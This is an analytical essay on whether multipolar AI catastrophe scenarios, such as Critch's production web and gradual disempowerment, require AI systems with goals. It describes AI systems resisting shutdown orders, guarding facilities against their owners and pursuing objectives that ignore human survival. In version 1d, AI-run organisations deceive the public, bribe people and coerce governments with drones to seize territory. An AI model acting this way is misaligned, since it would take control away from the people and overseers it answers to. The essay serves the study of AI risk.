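# Do AI catastrophe scenarios without a single plotter need AI systems with goals?

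## What the scenarios are, and what it means for an AI system to have a goal

In the literature on long-term AI risk, a catastrophe is an event or a slow change in which AI brings about human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The best-known accounts have a single plotter. One very capable AI system develops goals that conflict with human interests, works out that controlling people and resources would serve those goals, and takes control by stealth or by force. In other accounts, there is no plotter. Firms, governments and individuals hand ordinary work to many AI systems, which do it more or less as their owners ask, but the combined effect leaves people without influence, or without the means to live. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes one such scenario, the production web, in which automated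 companies trade with one another until they need nothing from people. In accounts of gradual disempowerment, human influence over the economy, culture and the state shrinks as AI replaces human participation.

Critics of scenarios with a single plotter argue that AI systems pursue such different things from one conversation, task or copy to the next that none of them could work towards a hidden aim for long. If the critics are right, AI systems could not scheme, which means pretending to be aligned (to want what their developers want) or hiding misbehaviour in order to gain power for later use. This objection may not apply to scenarios without a plotter, because a catastrophe that grows out of ordinary conduct may not depend on a hidden aim. But such a scenario may still depend on a hidden aim that the person describing it overlooked, for example in the firms' management software. Checking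 this requires knowing what counts as a goal, and people use the word for at least four different things.

### Many actors, one direction

Futurists call a scenario unipolar when one power dominates and multipolar when several powers coexist. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft from a philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, applies the distinction to artificial superintelligences, where either a single one shapes the future or several do through their cooperation and conflict. Critch uses the broader term "AI-enabled superpowers", which also covers companies and states that rely on AI. The broader usage fits the stories better, so here "multipolar scenario" means a future with many powerful AI-enabled actors and no dominant one.

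That only covers how many powers there are. Critch also describes the robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP, which tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. An example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one walker is distracted for a minute, the rest keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because someone always leads and chooses the route, but leaders and followers change places along the way and it hardly matters who leads. To keep one friend away from the restaurant, it may be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to separate that friend from the group. Critch suspects that some routes to catastrophe are similar, so that aligning or shutting down a particular AI system or company would not avert the outcome, and might even be harder than changing how society as a whole is arranged.

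In the restaurant example, every walker wants to eat. The straggler catches up for that reason, so the walk's robustness depends on a goal that all the members share. A process can therefore be "agent-agnostic" even when its members have goals. The term means that the result does not depend on who performs which step.

Critch's "flash war" is a better example of a process whose result nobody wants. Two countries each develop AI technology to monitor the other's arsenal and deter an attack. In one version, the detection systems retaliate automatically. In the other, human officers watch the output and have public instructions to retaliate with everything. In both versions, one country's system malfunctions and the resulting war kills everyone. Having officers rather than software retaliate doesn't change the outcome, because both versions rest on the practice of deterring large threats with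 large threats. Critch grants that a more reliable detector would also help, so the war is an accident as well as an agent-agnostic process.

A control loop, a mechanism that corrects departures from the path, probably keeps a process of this kind on course. In the production web, the loop is competition to produce. A firm that automates late loses ground, and a rival takes the step instead. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, explained the term "agent-agnostic" in a forum comment in terms of roles. In an agent-agnostic setting, the relation of producer to consumer and the shape of the market (whether monopolies exist, whether firms have captured their regulators, whether there are unions) explain the major decisions better than the characteristics of particular firms do.

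The same events can still be described agent by agent: many agents destroyed humanity together, and none was chiefly responsible. In the agent-agnostic description, competitive pressure led humans to lose control and then die out. Critch compares the two to chemical and biological accounts of the same human body. The first description suggests giving every agent a strong preference against pushing humans aside, while the second suggests easing competition and finding more cooperative ways for firms and states to deal with one another. Critch thinks both kinds of remedy are valuable and arguably necessary. Not all agent-agnostic processes are bad. They include the routines that keep high-reliability organisations (those that do dangerous work with few accidents) running.

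Two essays by Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, anticipated the idea. In "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), Alexander asked who perpetuates a system that everybody in it hates, and answered with the name of an ancient god, Moloch, because no particular member was to blame. In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), Alexander imagined a battery company and removed its human purposes one at a time. A design algorithm replaces the inventor who believes in progress, robots replace the workers with families to feed, business software replaces the chief executive who wants a yacht, and an automated fund replaces the shareholders. Finally, the company loses the mother who needed a car for the school soccer run, and its batteries go into trucks that haul raw materials for other companies. The early replacements are all good decisions if the aim is profit. Alexander did not expect the future to look like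 this, and thought superintelligence would arrive too abruptly for a whole economy to grow up around it.

The policy vocabulary comes from *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), which added structural risk to the two categories analysts already used, misuse and accidents. In both of those, a single agent, such as a malicious user or an incautious engineer, could have greatly reduced the chance of harm by behaving better. Structural risk arises when a technology changes the surroundings and incentives of decision-makers, and the danger would often stay much the same if any one of them behaved differently. The paper compares this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off. Its historical example is the European railway system of 1914, whose interlocking timetables required fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation and, on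 a reading that historians still dispute, helped to turn defensive decisions into a world war, even though the trains ran as their builders intended.

They also read an apparent accident this way. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that a jumpy car would compare badly with competitors' cars. Commentators blamed the car's vision system. Critch considers structural risk a fairly agent-agnostic idea and complains only that it draws little attention to the control loops. The forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022) equates one of its own ideas with Critch's process. It also warns that a category for risks in which structural causes are "especially important" would have vague boundaries, which is hard to deny, since structure plays some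 part in most harms.

### Four things called a goal

A *takeover goal* is an aim whose pursuit leads a system to plan for control over humanity. The system doesn't have to value control in itself. A system whose aim is to compute the digits of pi forever could have a takeover goal if it predicted that people might switch it off.

A *lasting final aim* is something that a system values for its own sake from one task to the next. Such an aim can be harmless. For example, a system might always care about the honesty of its own answers, and that aim would give it no reason to take over anything.

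A *task objective* is a limited aim that a system gets from instruction, training or a role, such as raising a firm's profit. An *as-if goal* is a direction in which a group or process reliably moves although none of its members aims at it. An industry in which costs fall every year has an as-if goal, but the flash war does not, because it ends badly without moving reliably in any direction.

| | Content | Duration | Consistency across contexts | Source |
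|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover goal | Anything that control over humanity would serve | Long enough to gain power and then use it | High for as long as the plan runs | Unintended effects of training, or a task objective with too few limits |
| Lasting final aim | Anything, harmless or not | Indefinite | High in every task, conversation and copy | The system's own motivations |
| Task objective | A limited result | The length of the task or role | As high as the sameness of the instructions | User, owner or developer |
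| As-if goal | A direction of change, such as cheaper production | As long as the pressure behind it | Visible in the whole; members may vary widely | Competition, rules, institutions |

These can overlap. A takeover goal may rest on a lasting final aim or grow out of a task objective that a system pursues too single-mindedly. Joe Carlsmith's *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025) lists the conditions that must hold before an AI system would seek power in the way the classic stories describe.

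Carlsmith begins with the system's agency. The system must be able to search over plans, choose among them by some criterion and carry them out. Its behaviour in a given case must actually result from such planning; a language model may be capable of planning and still produce its text in some other way. Its later behaviour must be consistent enough that it executes the plan instead of dropping it for something else, a condition Carlsmith calls "adequate execution coherence". The search must also include plans that involve going rogue, so the system must know enough about the world to see how it could get power and how that power would be useful.

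At least some of the system's motivations must also concern outcomes in the world, and outcomes far enough in the future that the system has time to gain power and then use it. A system with ten minutes left to finish a coding task may not have time to benefit from hacking into extra computers, even if they would be useful.

The last element is incentives, which Carlsmith thinks earlier writing, including some of Carlsmith's own, left too vague. Carlsmith compares an AI system to an employee who could try to steal $10 million through her company's payment system, with an even chance of success. Whether she tries depends on how content she is with her job, how much she wants the money given that she would have to live on the run, how strongly she objects to lying and stealing, and how much she dreads failing and possibly being arrested. An AI system's choice to go rogue depends on the same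 kinds of factors. Classic arguments could skip most of them because they assumed a system able to take over the world very easily and by many different routes. Such a system would not need to worry about failure, and it could probably find a route that its inhibitions did not block. For a weaker system, these factors may well favour not going rogue.

This is at the demanding end of the scale because a system must meet all the conditions together. Several of them, taken singly, describe a good employee. Carlsmith expects developers to build systems that meet the conditions on agency and motivation more or less deliberately, because customers will want systems that can take on jobs like "help this company grow over the next five years". A task objective can therefore already involve a concern with outcomes and a fairly long horizon. For a takeover goal, the system also has to consider rogue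 options and find one of them worth choosing, which software doesn't need to do to raise a company's output.

The inconsistency objection holds that AI systems lack execution coherence. Read literally, execution coherence requires only that a system stick to its plan until the plan is done, which is less than holding one aim through every conversation. But a takeover plan that ran through thousands of separate sessions and copies would require nearly that much consistency. Cross-context consistency is the degree to which a system pursues the same aim in different tasks, conversations and copies. How much of it a scenario needs therefore depends on how the scenario divides up the work.

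Carlsmith also considers scenarios without a single dominant system. Under what Carlsmith calls "global vulnerability conditions", humanity keeps its power only because AI systems choose not to seek it, because people succeed in limiting the systems' options, or both. Even then, the danger depends on AI systems choosing to seek power. In an agent-agnostic process, people could lose their power without any AI system choosing to seek it.

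### A charter, a corporation and a market

Suppose a company uses a language model that keeps no memory between sessions. The company's software starts each session by giving it the same charter: raise the company's profit, stay within the law, and answer to the board. Over a year the model negotiates several hundred contracts, all of which favor the company. Someone who saw only the contracts might conclude that the model wants profit.

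There is a simple way to check. Rewrite the charter overnight so that it puts employees' wages first. If the next morning's sessions pursue wages just as energetically, then the model had a task objective, and the charter accounted for its persistence. If the sessions keep sliding back to profit, or if the model tampers with the new text, then something in the model has outlasted the instruction and a lasting final aim becomes a serious hypothesis. (Only a hypothesis, because a habit from training could produce some of the same sliding without any aim behind it.)

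If the sessions follow the new charter, the year of steady profit-seeking was still real, but it came from a file and from the people who had reasons to leave that file unchanged. Planning and strategic judgement can also lie outside the software. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had no aims and no understanding of its situation; people spent years planning the attack. A much more capable AI system, also without aims, could help an intelligence agency seize control of a country if the agency's staff made the plan, chose when to act and kept the operation hidden.

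It seems fair to say that the staff and the software then form a single agent with a takeover goal, but it still matters which part of that agent has the goal. Courts, police and access controls can act on the staff, who can direct only so many systems at once and have to communicate, which somebody may notice. Retraining the model would not change their goal. An objective can also come from outside the model without anyone planning to seize anything. A sales target, a bonus scheme and a standing instruction can give the model the same objective every day for years.

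A corporation can replace its whole staff over twenty years and still sell insurance, defend its market share and pay its old debts. We would naturally say that it has kept its goals. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, takes this literally, in line with a theory of group agency that List developed with the philosopher Philip Pettit. On that theory, an intentional agent has states that represent how things are and states that encode how it would like things to be, and it can act on its environment on the basis of both. In a company, the accounts and forecasts would be the first kind of state, the board's targets would be the second, and the power to hire, sue and sign contracts would let it act.

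List's argument that some groups really are agents is based on how social scientists explain their behaviour. Economists explain what firms do, and many scholars of international relations explain what states do, by ascribing beliefs and aims to the firm or state as a whole. If nobody can make sense of the behaviour without this ascription, that is a provisional reason to think it true, just as physicists have reason to believe in electromagnetic fields because they cannot explain certain phenomena without them. The argument applies only to groups whose behaviour cannot be explained otherwise. The pedestrians who happen to be on a street are not such a group. Neither are workers on strike or villagers who cooperate to provide a public good, because although they coordinate and may share intentions, only the individuals are agents. A group whose members disagree can still be an agent if explaining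 its overall conduct requires ascribing beliefs and aims to the group.

Formal results by List and Pettit count against the view that a company's aims are only its members' aims added together. Suppose, for example, that a board of three has a rule that it will build a plant if, and only if, demand is sufficient, credit is cheap and the site is safe, and that it votes on each condition separately. Each director doubts just one condition, a different one in each case. Every condition then passes by two votes to one, and the board builds the plant, although each director, asked privately, would have said no. List allows that in extreme cases a group can hold an attitude that none of its members holds.

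How far this differs from an as-if goal depends on one's theory of agency. The philosopher Daniel Dennett counts anything as an agent if treating it as one lets us predict its behaviour usefully and in quantity, so on his view a sufficiently useful as-if goal is a real goal. List thinks successful prediction is good evidence that a group's beliefs and aims exist, but that their existence is a further fact about how the group works. Spiegel (2026) continues the argument in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, contrasting List and Pettit's theory with an evolutionary account that draws on the psychologist Michael Tomasello, and asking in the subtitle whether groups really exist.

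List also describes group agents as a special case of AI, with social rather than electronic hardware, and expects new technology to blur the line between the two. If that is right, the corporation could replace its people with software and keep its goals, as long as its targets, accounts and decision rules survived the change. None of the AI systems doing its work would have to hold those goals for longer than a session.

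The case for calling a market an agent is much weaker. A market has no board, adopts no targets, and cannot sign anything. Prices carry information about what is scarce, so they could loosely be called representations, but no part of a market encodes how things ought to be, so it would not meet List's conditions for agency. A market can still move in a steady direction. Where customers care about price, firms with low costs grow and firms with high costs shrink, so average costs fall whether or not any manager has tried to lower them. This is selection, the growth of some firms or practices at the expense of others because of what they do. The fall in costs is an as-if goal.

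Alexander gives a small example of such a market. One company turns steel into mining robots, another uses mining robots to produce steel, and each accepts the other's product as payment. Neither company's objective involves the universe, but together they could end up covering it with steel and robots. But Alexander notes that the first companies must sell to people, the next ones must sell to companies that sell to people, and every chain of investment starts with a human investor, so a closed loop could form only by accident. Alexander could imagine this happening through a long supply chain. If a hundred layers separate a raw-materials firm from any human customer, and each layer is slightly misaligned with the one it serves, the hundredth may be very far from what people want. No firm would need a takeover goal, but each would have to fall slightly short of what its customer wanted.

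Some researchers call markets and cultures something close to agents. *Aligning what?*, an entry in a review of AI safety research, describes a small agenda, with an estimated five to ten full-time researchers, that treats cultures as "quasi-agential" and markets as resembling intelligence, and aims to align them along with individual AI systems. Critch considered informally defining an agent as a robust agent-agnostic process that runs on other agents. To qualify, the process must have a boundary with its environment that cuts across the boundaries of its host agents, and it must tend to keep working when somebody interferes with one of those hosts. Critch thought the definition might suggest interesting research but declined to use it, because calling such processes agents would cause more confusion than it was worth.

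The caution looks right. The definition requires no beliefs or aims, so an arms race could satisfy it as easily as a corporation could, and saying that a market wants production would add nothing to the observation that production keeps rising. It would also suggest the wrong remedies. Developers can retrain a model and a board can rewrite a charter, but a market has no weights or charter to change. People can change the taxes, treaties and terms of trade that keep it on its course, and Critch advises looking for control loops of that sort outside the things usually treated as agents.

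## The production web: what each step asks of the firms

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* tells the production web story in four versions, numbered 1a to 1d. Version 1a begins with a research advance that combines language processing with planning. Software companies use it to build "management assistants", which analyze a company's cash flows, workflows, messages and staff relationships and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that they can let the assistant direct their staff, so they automate most of their own work. At this stage, the assistant needs only a task objective, which is to give profitable advice to the company that bought it. The story would still work if the assistant kept no memory from one day to the next, because managers decide whether to buy it and how much to leave to it.

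Companies that keep people in charge of most decisions then fall behind, which puts pressure on all the others to automate. Automation spreads through selection, so no AI system has to want it to spread. One reader objected that Critch assumes that a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change, although big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may resent the new methods. If the reader is right, this step is slower or less certain, but it still doesn't require AI systems with goals.

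The most automated companies can close deals faster and negotiate more inventively, and a small economy forms among them. It includes materials, real estate, construction and utilities firms, along with a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can build almost anything, given materials, a site, electricity and some 3D printers to start with. Together these firms need no outside input. A task objective is enough here too, and nobody has to intend for the group to become self-sufficient, because a firm told to raise its output or profit has an ordinary reason to prefer a supplier that answers in seconds.

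Then one of these companies develops an engineering assistant that can write software, including upgrades to the management assistant. Within a few years, software and robots replace the human workers at most of the companies, and the workers leave with very generous retirement packages. Each system still needs no goal beyond its own task. But software now revises the software that runs the firms, and people may no longer check how each revision changes a firm's priorities. At this step, the objectives could easily drift from what the owners meant without any system intending it.

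Boards and regulators lose track of what the firms are doing for ordinary reasons. The firms switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, so auditors have no paper trail. Lawyers can't make a case against the firms either, because antitrust policy is based on harm to consumers, who are getting plenty of cheap goods. Board members worry, but they cannot tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity".

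The word "appeasing" suggests a motive. A system that appeases people gives them enough to keep them from interfering, which would be close to scheming if the system also hid its reasons. But the word can also describe ordinary business, where companies please customers because customers pay, and stop when other buyers pay better. On that reading, the firms have no hidden aim, and the board is uncertain because the business is fast and complex. This reading still requires that nobody at the firm, human or software, gives the board a clear account of where things are heading.

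### Facilities that nobody can stop

People eventually become certain that the firms' objectives conflict with human survival. By then, Critch writes, the facilities are "so pervasive, well-defended, and intertwined with our basic needs" that nobody can stop them. This step looks more like the work of a system with the goal of keeping itself running than any earlier step does.

Some of the defences could begin as ordinary security. Companies already fence their plants and protect their networks against thieves and competitors, and software told to keep a plant running could buy the same protection. In version 1d, the largest automated organisations fortify themselves against one another in case they ever go to war. But security against thieves does not keep out a plant's owner, and a board or a court can normally order the plant to close. The defences would stop them only if the software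 ignored the order or treated the people who gave it as intruders.

A system that guarded its factory would be resisting being stopped, but it would not need a takeover goal, because it could guard one factory without planning to control humanity. A government's army could capture such factories one at a time, though, unless the firms defended each other or the army depended on their supplies. If the firms did organise a common defence against governments, they would be doing much of what the classic takeover stories describe.

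Version 1c offers a way around this, since people's dependence on the web largely protects it. Some people ask their governments to shut the web down and return to an economy with human workers. The governments find that they could do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies "and the people depending on them to survive", so they leave the web alone. People who would starve without the firms' products have their own reasons to protect the firms. If they were the only ones protecting them, the software would need no interest in its own survival. But Critch also makes the companies a party to the imagined war and keeps the sentence about well-defended facilities.

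Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, compare this kind of entrenchment to several other cases. Some ants that feed on acacia trees lose the ability to digest anything else and end up protecting the trees. This fits dependence well, since the tree has no plan. The oil industry is hard to regulate partly because oil companies interfere with regulators, through people whose salaries are at stake. In an automated company, software would have to do the lobbying, which it could do as an assigned task. The comparison with colonies that grew strong enough to revolt against their home countries works less well, because colonists wanted independence and the production web is supposed to work without that sort of goal.

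Dependence also protects the firms only as long as they supply people with things they need, and in the story they supply less and less. A government can close a company that no longer feeds anyone without causing hunger. Unless something else protects the firms in the last stage, they must therefore keep people supplied until the damage to land, water and air is beyond repair. The 2023 version comes closer to meeting this condition, because the change is so gradual that people struggle to act together against it, and it eventually becomes irreversible.

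Gradual change, however, leaves time to prepare. A government could build up stocks of food, keep some farms and power stations in human hands, and close the automated plants one by one. Dependence explains why a sudden shutdown would be terrible, but a slow one fails entirely because of the choices people make under competition. In version 1c, countries with loose rules attract the companies and boom, while countries with strict rules relax them or lose significance. Any government that started a careful withdrawal would bear the losses alone.

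### Production after the customers have gone

In the last step, the firms use up or destroy resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen. A firm that sells to people would normally stop producing when people stopped buying. In the production web, firms sell to each other, so production can continue as long as each firm's objective counts sales to machine-run companies as success, as an instruction to raise output or revenue would. This step requires the firms' objectives to give no weight to resources such as farmland, but it doesn't require the firms to want to harm anyone.

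The harm itself may not require objectives. Critch and Russell point out that algal blooms take energy from the sun and materials from the sea, and sometimes release toxins that harm other sea life and human swimmers. A bloom is a loop of production and consumption that runs without people and poisons some of them as a side effect. Unlike a bloom, an automated economy has operators who could, in principle, tell it to stop. The question is then why the objective stays in place after people understand what it leads to.

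One could loosely say that each company in Critch's story is "maximizing production" in its sector, but its true objective is a large, opaque network of parameters that developers tuned for productive business practices during the early boom in management software. Later in the story, people find that the companies have been optimising for objectives "misaligned with preserving our long-term well-being and existence". The companies therefore have goals that diverge from human survival, but no system in the story plans to gain control over humanity.

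Of the four kinds of goal set out earlier, the firms' objective is hard to class as a simple task objective. Nobody renews it every morning, and it is in trained parameters rather than in a charter that the board could rewrite overnight. It also stays in force for years after the people it affects have turned against it. This makes it more like a lasting final aim, held by the firm or by the software that runs it. (How far off an objective has to be before the firm counts as misaligned is a separate matter.)

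In a less demanding version, each board could change the instruction at any time but leaves it alone, because a company that set aside farmland would lose business to one that did not. Competition and human choice would then keep the objective in place, and the AI systems would only need to follow orders. This differs from version 1a, where the boards do not understand what their companies are doing. It would also be easier to interrupt, since the boards could agree to end it.

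The resources in Critch's list also differ in who owns them. Nobody owns the atmosphere, so many firms could each damage it a little if regulators failed to prevent them. Farmland has owners, and as food grew scarce, people who still had money would pay more for it, which would give some firms a reason to keep farming. People would lose the farmland too only after losing most of their income or property. Version 1a includes little explanation of how a population that left work with generous packages and can buy almost anything cheaply would become that poor.

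### What the versions change

Critch varied the story to show that the outcome does not depend on who takes which step.

| Version | What differs | What the firms pursue | Why people cannot stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Management jobs go first; firms switch from banks to digital currencies | Roughly, maximum production in each sector; true objectives opaque | Facilities are widespread, well defended and tied to basic needs |
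| 1b | Engineering jobs go first; a management assistant comes later | As in 1a | As in 1a |
| 1c | Banks automate; governments demand reports but compete to attract the firms | As in 1a | As in 1a, and a shutdown would mean civil war |
| 1d | Automated organisations spread through the economy within months | Roughly, maximum production and exchange; true objectives opaque | As in 1a, after the organisations have used propaganda, gifts and armed drones |
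| Critch and Russell | Software learns its objectives by imitating business leaders | A mixture of profitability, size, market share and social status | Facilities are widespread, secure and necessary; a shutdown might still work, at great cost |

Version 1b reverses the order in which jobs disappear. A coding assistant first automates engineers, sometimes including the chief technology officer, and companies then use it to build negotiation software. In 1c, banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments require companies to report regularly on what they spend, how the spending relates to their objectives and how those objectives will benefit society. The outcome is the same because some countries require less. Critch argues that, for the web to become independent, it matters only that banks and governments eventually fall behind, not how or when.

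Version 1d is faster and much stranger. A fictional company, CoinMart, launches a digital currency and gives away software for automated bargaining to encourage its use. Developers use the software to build decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which run on code and carry out their contracts automatically. There are five DAOs by day 30 and dozens by day 60. By day 150, they have business arrangements with almost every major company. In the second half of the year, one DAO that has done well on the stock market starts to build free solar-powered houses, at first with about 100,000 human carpenters and then with robots. In the second year, three DAOs begin to cover the planet with factories that build more factories, each of which takes about six hours to assemble.

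The DAOs in version 1d behave very differently from the firms in version 1a. Some run anonymous news sites, conceal that a DAO operates them, and leak true information about companies to make those companies more willing to deal. They give homeowners cars and yachts to discourage them from supporting regulation. A DAO brokers the abolition of nuclear weapons, and lethal drones visit some heads of state to pressure them to comply. The three expanding DAOs then divide the Earth and the space above it into sectors. No single system is in charge, but several deceive people, disarm governments and seize territory, so on any ordinary reading they have takeover goals, even if they seek control only for the sake of production and trade. Version 1d therefore shows that a multipolar catastrophe can still have plotters.

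Critch and Russell moved in the other direction. In their version, average quality of life improves in almost every country at first, and some idealistic companies keep their human workers until cheaper competitors overtake them. The firms' objectives come from imitating human executives, so they are recognisably business objectives. The ending is also less final, because people must decide together when and how to physically shut the web down. At best, they succeed and go through decades of economic dislocation, deprivation and possibly famine. At worst, they end up in a military conflict with the companies or die out before they can organise a defence. A military conflict would again require companies that fight back.

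Critch varied which jobs were automated first, what the banks did and how fast it all happened, but every version includes competition, automation, the loss of oversight and software whose objective leaves out human survival. The variations therefore support the claim that it hardly matters who automates first, but they don't test whether the ending depends on what the firms pursue. Several stories with the same ending, all at least partly by the same writer, can illustrate robustness, but they aren't evidence that a real economy would behave that way.

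Critch and Russell's four-point summary of the story does not mention misaligned objectives. AI spread while it was useful. People then handed over control under pressure to work faster inside the company and to deal with other fully automated companies. They failed to agree on when to slow down or stop. Once the loop had closed, the firms had "no production- or consumption-driven incentive to protect human well-being". The last point is probably right, but the missing incentive leads to disaster only if the firms respond to nothing else. A company whose software gave real weight to human welfare would have a reason to protect people even when no customer paid for it. The summary assumes that the firms are indifferent to human welfare.

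### How far competition explains the outcome

The control loop of competition favours faster and more powerful ways of producing things and eliminates slower and weaker ones. Critch counts human beings among the slower ones. Someone who has identified the loop does not need to know the order of events to predict that machines will tend to replace people.

The loop explains the earlier steps well: the spread of the software, the decline of firms that hold back, the preference for automated partners and the pressure on regulators. It explains much less about the ending. Firms that sold everything to people and left the aquifers alone would also compete to produce cheaply, provided that the law bound all of them equally. The loop doesn't account for objectives that ignore human survival, which in version 1a come from how developers trained the software.

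Critch's agent-by-agent and agent-agnostic descriptions therefore suggest remedies that act at different points in the story. Changing the agents' preferences would mainly affect the last steps, because firms that cared about human survival would not drain the water supply. Easing competition would act earlier, when a board decides how much to automate and a government decides how strictly to regulate. Critch treats easing competition as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested parties produce a good result. He admits that nobody has yet worked out what level of competitive pressure would be tolerable in a given industry, or what its members would need to see before accepting a new arrangement as more cooperative.

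Critch and Russell make the second remedy more concrete. They want one or more institutions to watch how the world's algorithms interact and to judge whether humanity can still shut down or redirect what they call the algorithmic economy. Auditing single companies would not be enough, because every firm in the web could pass its own audit while the firms together formed a closed loop. They sort risks by who is accountable and put the production web under "diffusion of responsibility", where no one is primarily responsible for creating or using the technology. Their real-world example is the 2010 flash crash, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People later reversed the damage.

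### Where other researchers placed the story

Two researchers who compared seven takeover scenarios in 2021 classified the production web as a slow, multipolar takeover and version 1d as a fast one. In both, they said, developers had trained the systems on a bad objective and the systems had learned it faithfully. They considered the production web's objective worse than those in some similar stories, where AI systems at least try to make the world look good to people. The production web's systems are trained to produce, whether or not people approve.

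Much of this apparently strong support for the view that the story needs goals follows from a definition. The researchers defined an AI takeover as a scenario in which AI systems with goals that are undesirable by human standards make the most consequential decisions about the future, so a story whose systems had no such goals could not have been on their list. They also assumed highly agentic, generally capable systems in all seven scenarios, and left open whether AI systems without agency could cause a catastrophe in some other way. Their classification fairly describes the story as Critch wrote it, but it cannot show whether a version with less goal-directed software would end the same way.

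*Threat Model Literature Review* (2022), by safety researchers at DeepMind, separates what goes wrong technically from how the fault leads to catastrophe. For the production web, it identifies the technical fault as specification gaming, in which training rewards behaviour that the designers did not really want, and the path to catastrophe as the interaction of multiple systems. Eight of the ten accounts it reviews reach catastrophe through a misaligned system that seeks power, and the production web is one of the other two.

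This seems the better fit for versions 1a to 1c, since it allows for faulty objectives without assuming that any system seeks power. Version 1d would fit better with the other eight. The reviewers found the story plausible because society already has similar problems without advanced AI, and gave fossil fuel companies as an example. The weakness they recorded was an objection from commenters on Critch's post, who thought such failures would no longer threaten human existence if each AI system did what its user wanted.

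### Critch's estimates and "industrial dehumanization"

In the discussion that followed the 2021 post, Critch put the chance of extinction through a race to the bottom at 10% or more. In this scenario, two or more cultures gradually sacrifice safety and control over their technology until humanity dies out without having chosen to. He put the chance of a unipolar takeover at about 3% at most. He said he would bet on the first at 10% and against the second at 3%, so the numbers are a floor and a ceiling rather than best guesses. Both were well below what he would have said three years earlier, because computer scientists had begun to discuss harmful outcomes more openly and governments were pressing to regulate the industry.

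By October 2024, Critch was far more pessimistic. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he gave humanity about a 35% chance of losing control of one of the first few AGI systems (artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities) in a way that leads to extinction. He gave a further 50% chance to a slower path, in which people survive the arrival of AGI but gradually cede control of the Earth to it and then die from pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or a combination of these, leaving a 15% chance of survival. On the slower path, he expected people to cede most of this control between 2030 and 2040, and the last people to die between 2040 and 2050.

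These are personal forecasts, and the categories changed between the two dates, because losing control of an early AGI system covers more than a takeover by a single power. Critch still considered the gradual path more likely, though by a smaller margin. He now calls it extinction by "industrial dehumanization," in which industries automate one after another until together they can sustain an economy without people as producers or consumers.

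The larger change is in what drives the process. In the 2021 story, nearly everyone would have stopped it if they could. In 2024, Critch expects between 1% and 10% of humans to willingly tolerate the dehumanisation of the economy and gain power from it, until they too are dead and AI systems have replaced them. He calls their attitude successionism, meaning that they accept machines as a species that will succeed humanity. From conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he thinks that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, feel all right about causing human extinction for the sake of other goals. He did not survey developers systematically, and those who say this to a colleague may not act on it.

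If Critch is right about these people, the AI systems could have very few goals of their own. He notes that they might be "aligned" in the sense that they obey successionist creators or users. They would still have task objectives, but the disregard for human survival would come from the people instructing them rather than from opaque parameters, as in version 1a. This makes it much easier to explain why firms keep producing after they stop serving people. It also brings back something like human plotters, although Critch imagines loose, temporary alliances among people with different motives rather than a single conspiracy.

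Several readers doubted that the process could continue all the way to human extinction. One pointed out that most economic and political power is held by people who would strongly oppose extinction, so the main difficulty might be getting them to agree that it was coming and on which policies would prevent it. Another thought that any technology advanced enough for industrial dehumanization would kill people sooner and more directly. Critch agreed about the next decade, but his forecast extends to 2050.

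Critch's remedy is for people to act as a special interest group and hold on to industries that serve humans and are of no use to machines, such as healthcare, agriculture, education and entertainment. Companies in those industries would have a commercial reason to lobby for policies that keep their customers alive. A reader asked how people could keep this influence without economic, political or military power to enforce it. Critch replied that they could not, and that humans must, almost by definition, keep some economic or political power over machines to survive.

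## Gradual disempowerment: what it asks of AI systems

Critch's story is mainly about firms. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a similar argument about culture and the state as well as the economy. They think people could lose their influence over all three as AI improves in small steps, without a sudden leap in capability and without AI systems coordinating to seize power. Their argument has six claims:

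1. Large societal systems, such as governments and economies, give people roughly what they want today, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep these systems in line in two ways: through deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and by supplying the labour and thought on which the systems run.
3. If the systems come to need less human labour and thought, both kinds of influence will weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
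4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may follow those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse. A rich industry, for example, can use its money to obtain regulations that make it richer.
6. If several systems drift far enough together, people will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and may not even be able to feed themselves.

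Kulveit and colleagues apply the word "alignment" to societies as well as software. They call an economy aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. A misaligned economy could therefore consist entirely of AI systems that do what their users ask. Kulveit and colleagues expect that the drift could happen while every system successfully pursued its own local goals. Only the fourth claim is directly about how AI systems behave. The others are about people and institutions, and require only that the AI systems be good at their work.

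### Voting, buying and being needed

Explicit control covers what people do on purpose to steer a society, such as voting, boycotting, striking and donating. Implicit alignment comes from institutions needing people. A government that depends on taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has reasons to keep them alive, educated and fairly content, even if it never holds an election. Kulveit and colleagues think that implicit alignment may matter more, and that people overlook it because nobody has seen a society without it.

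Their figures for the United States show how much the economy still depends on people. Consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. About 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour, a share that has changed little for over a century. The two figures are connected because most people can buy things only if somebody pays them to work. The economy looks as if it were trying to help people, even though the farmers, lorry drivers and baristas who supply a cup of coffee are mostly looking after themselves.

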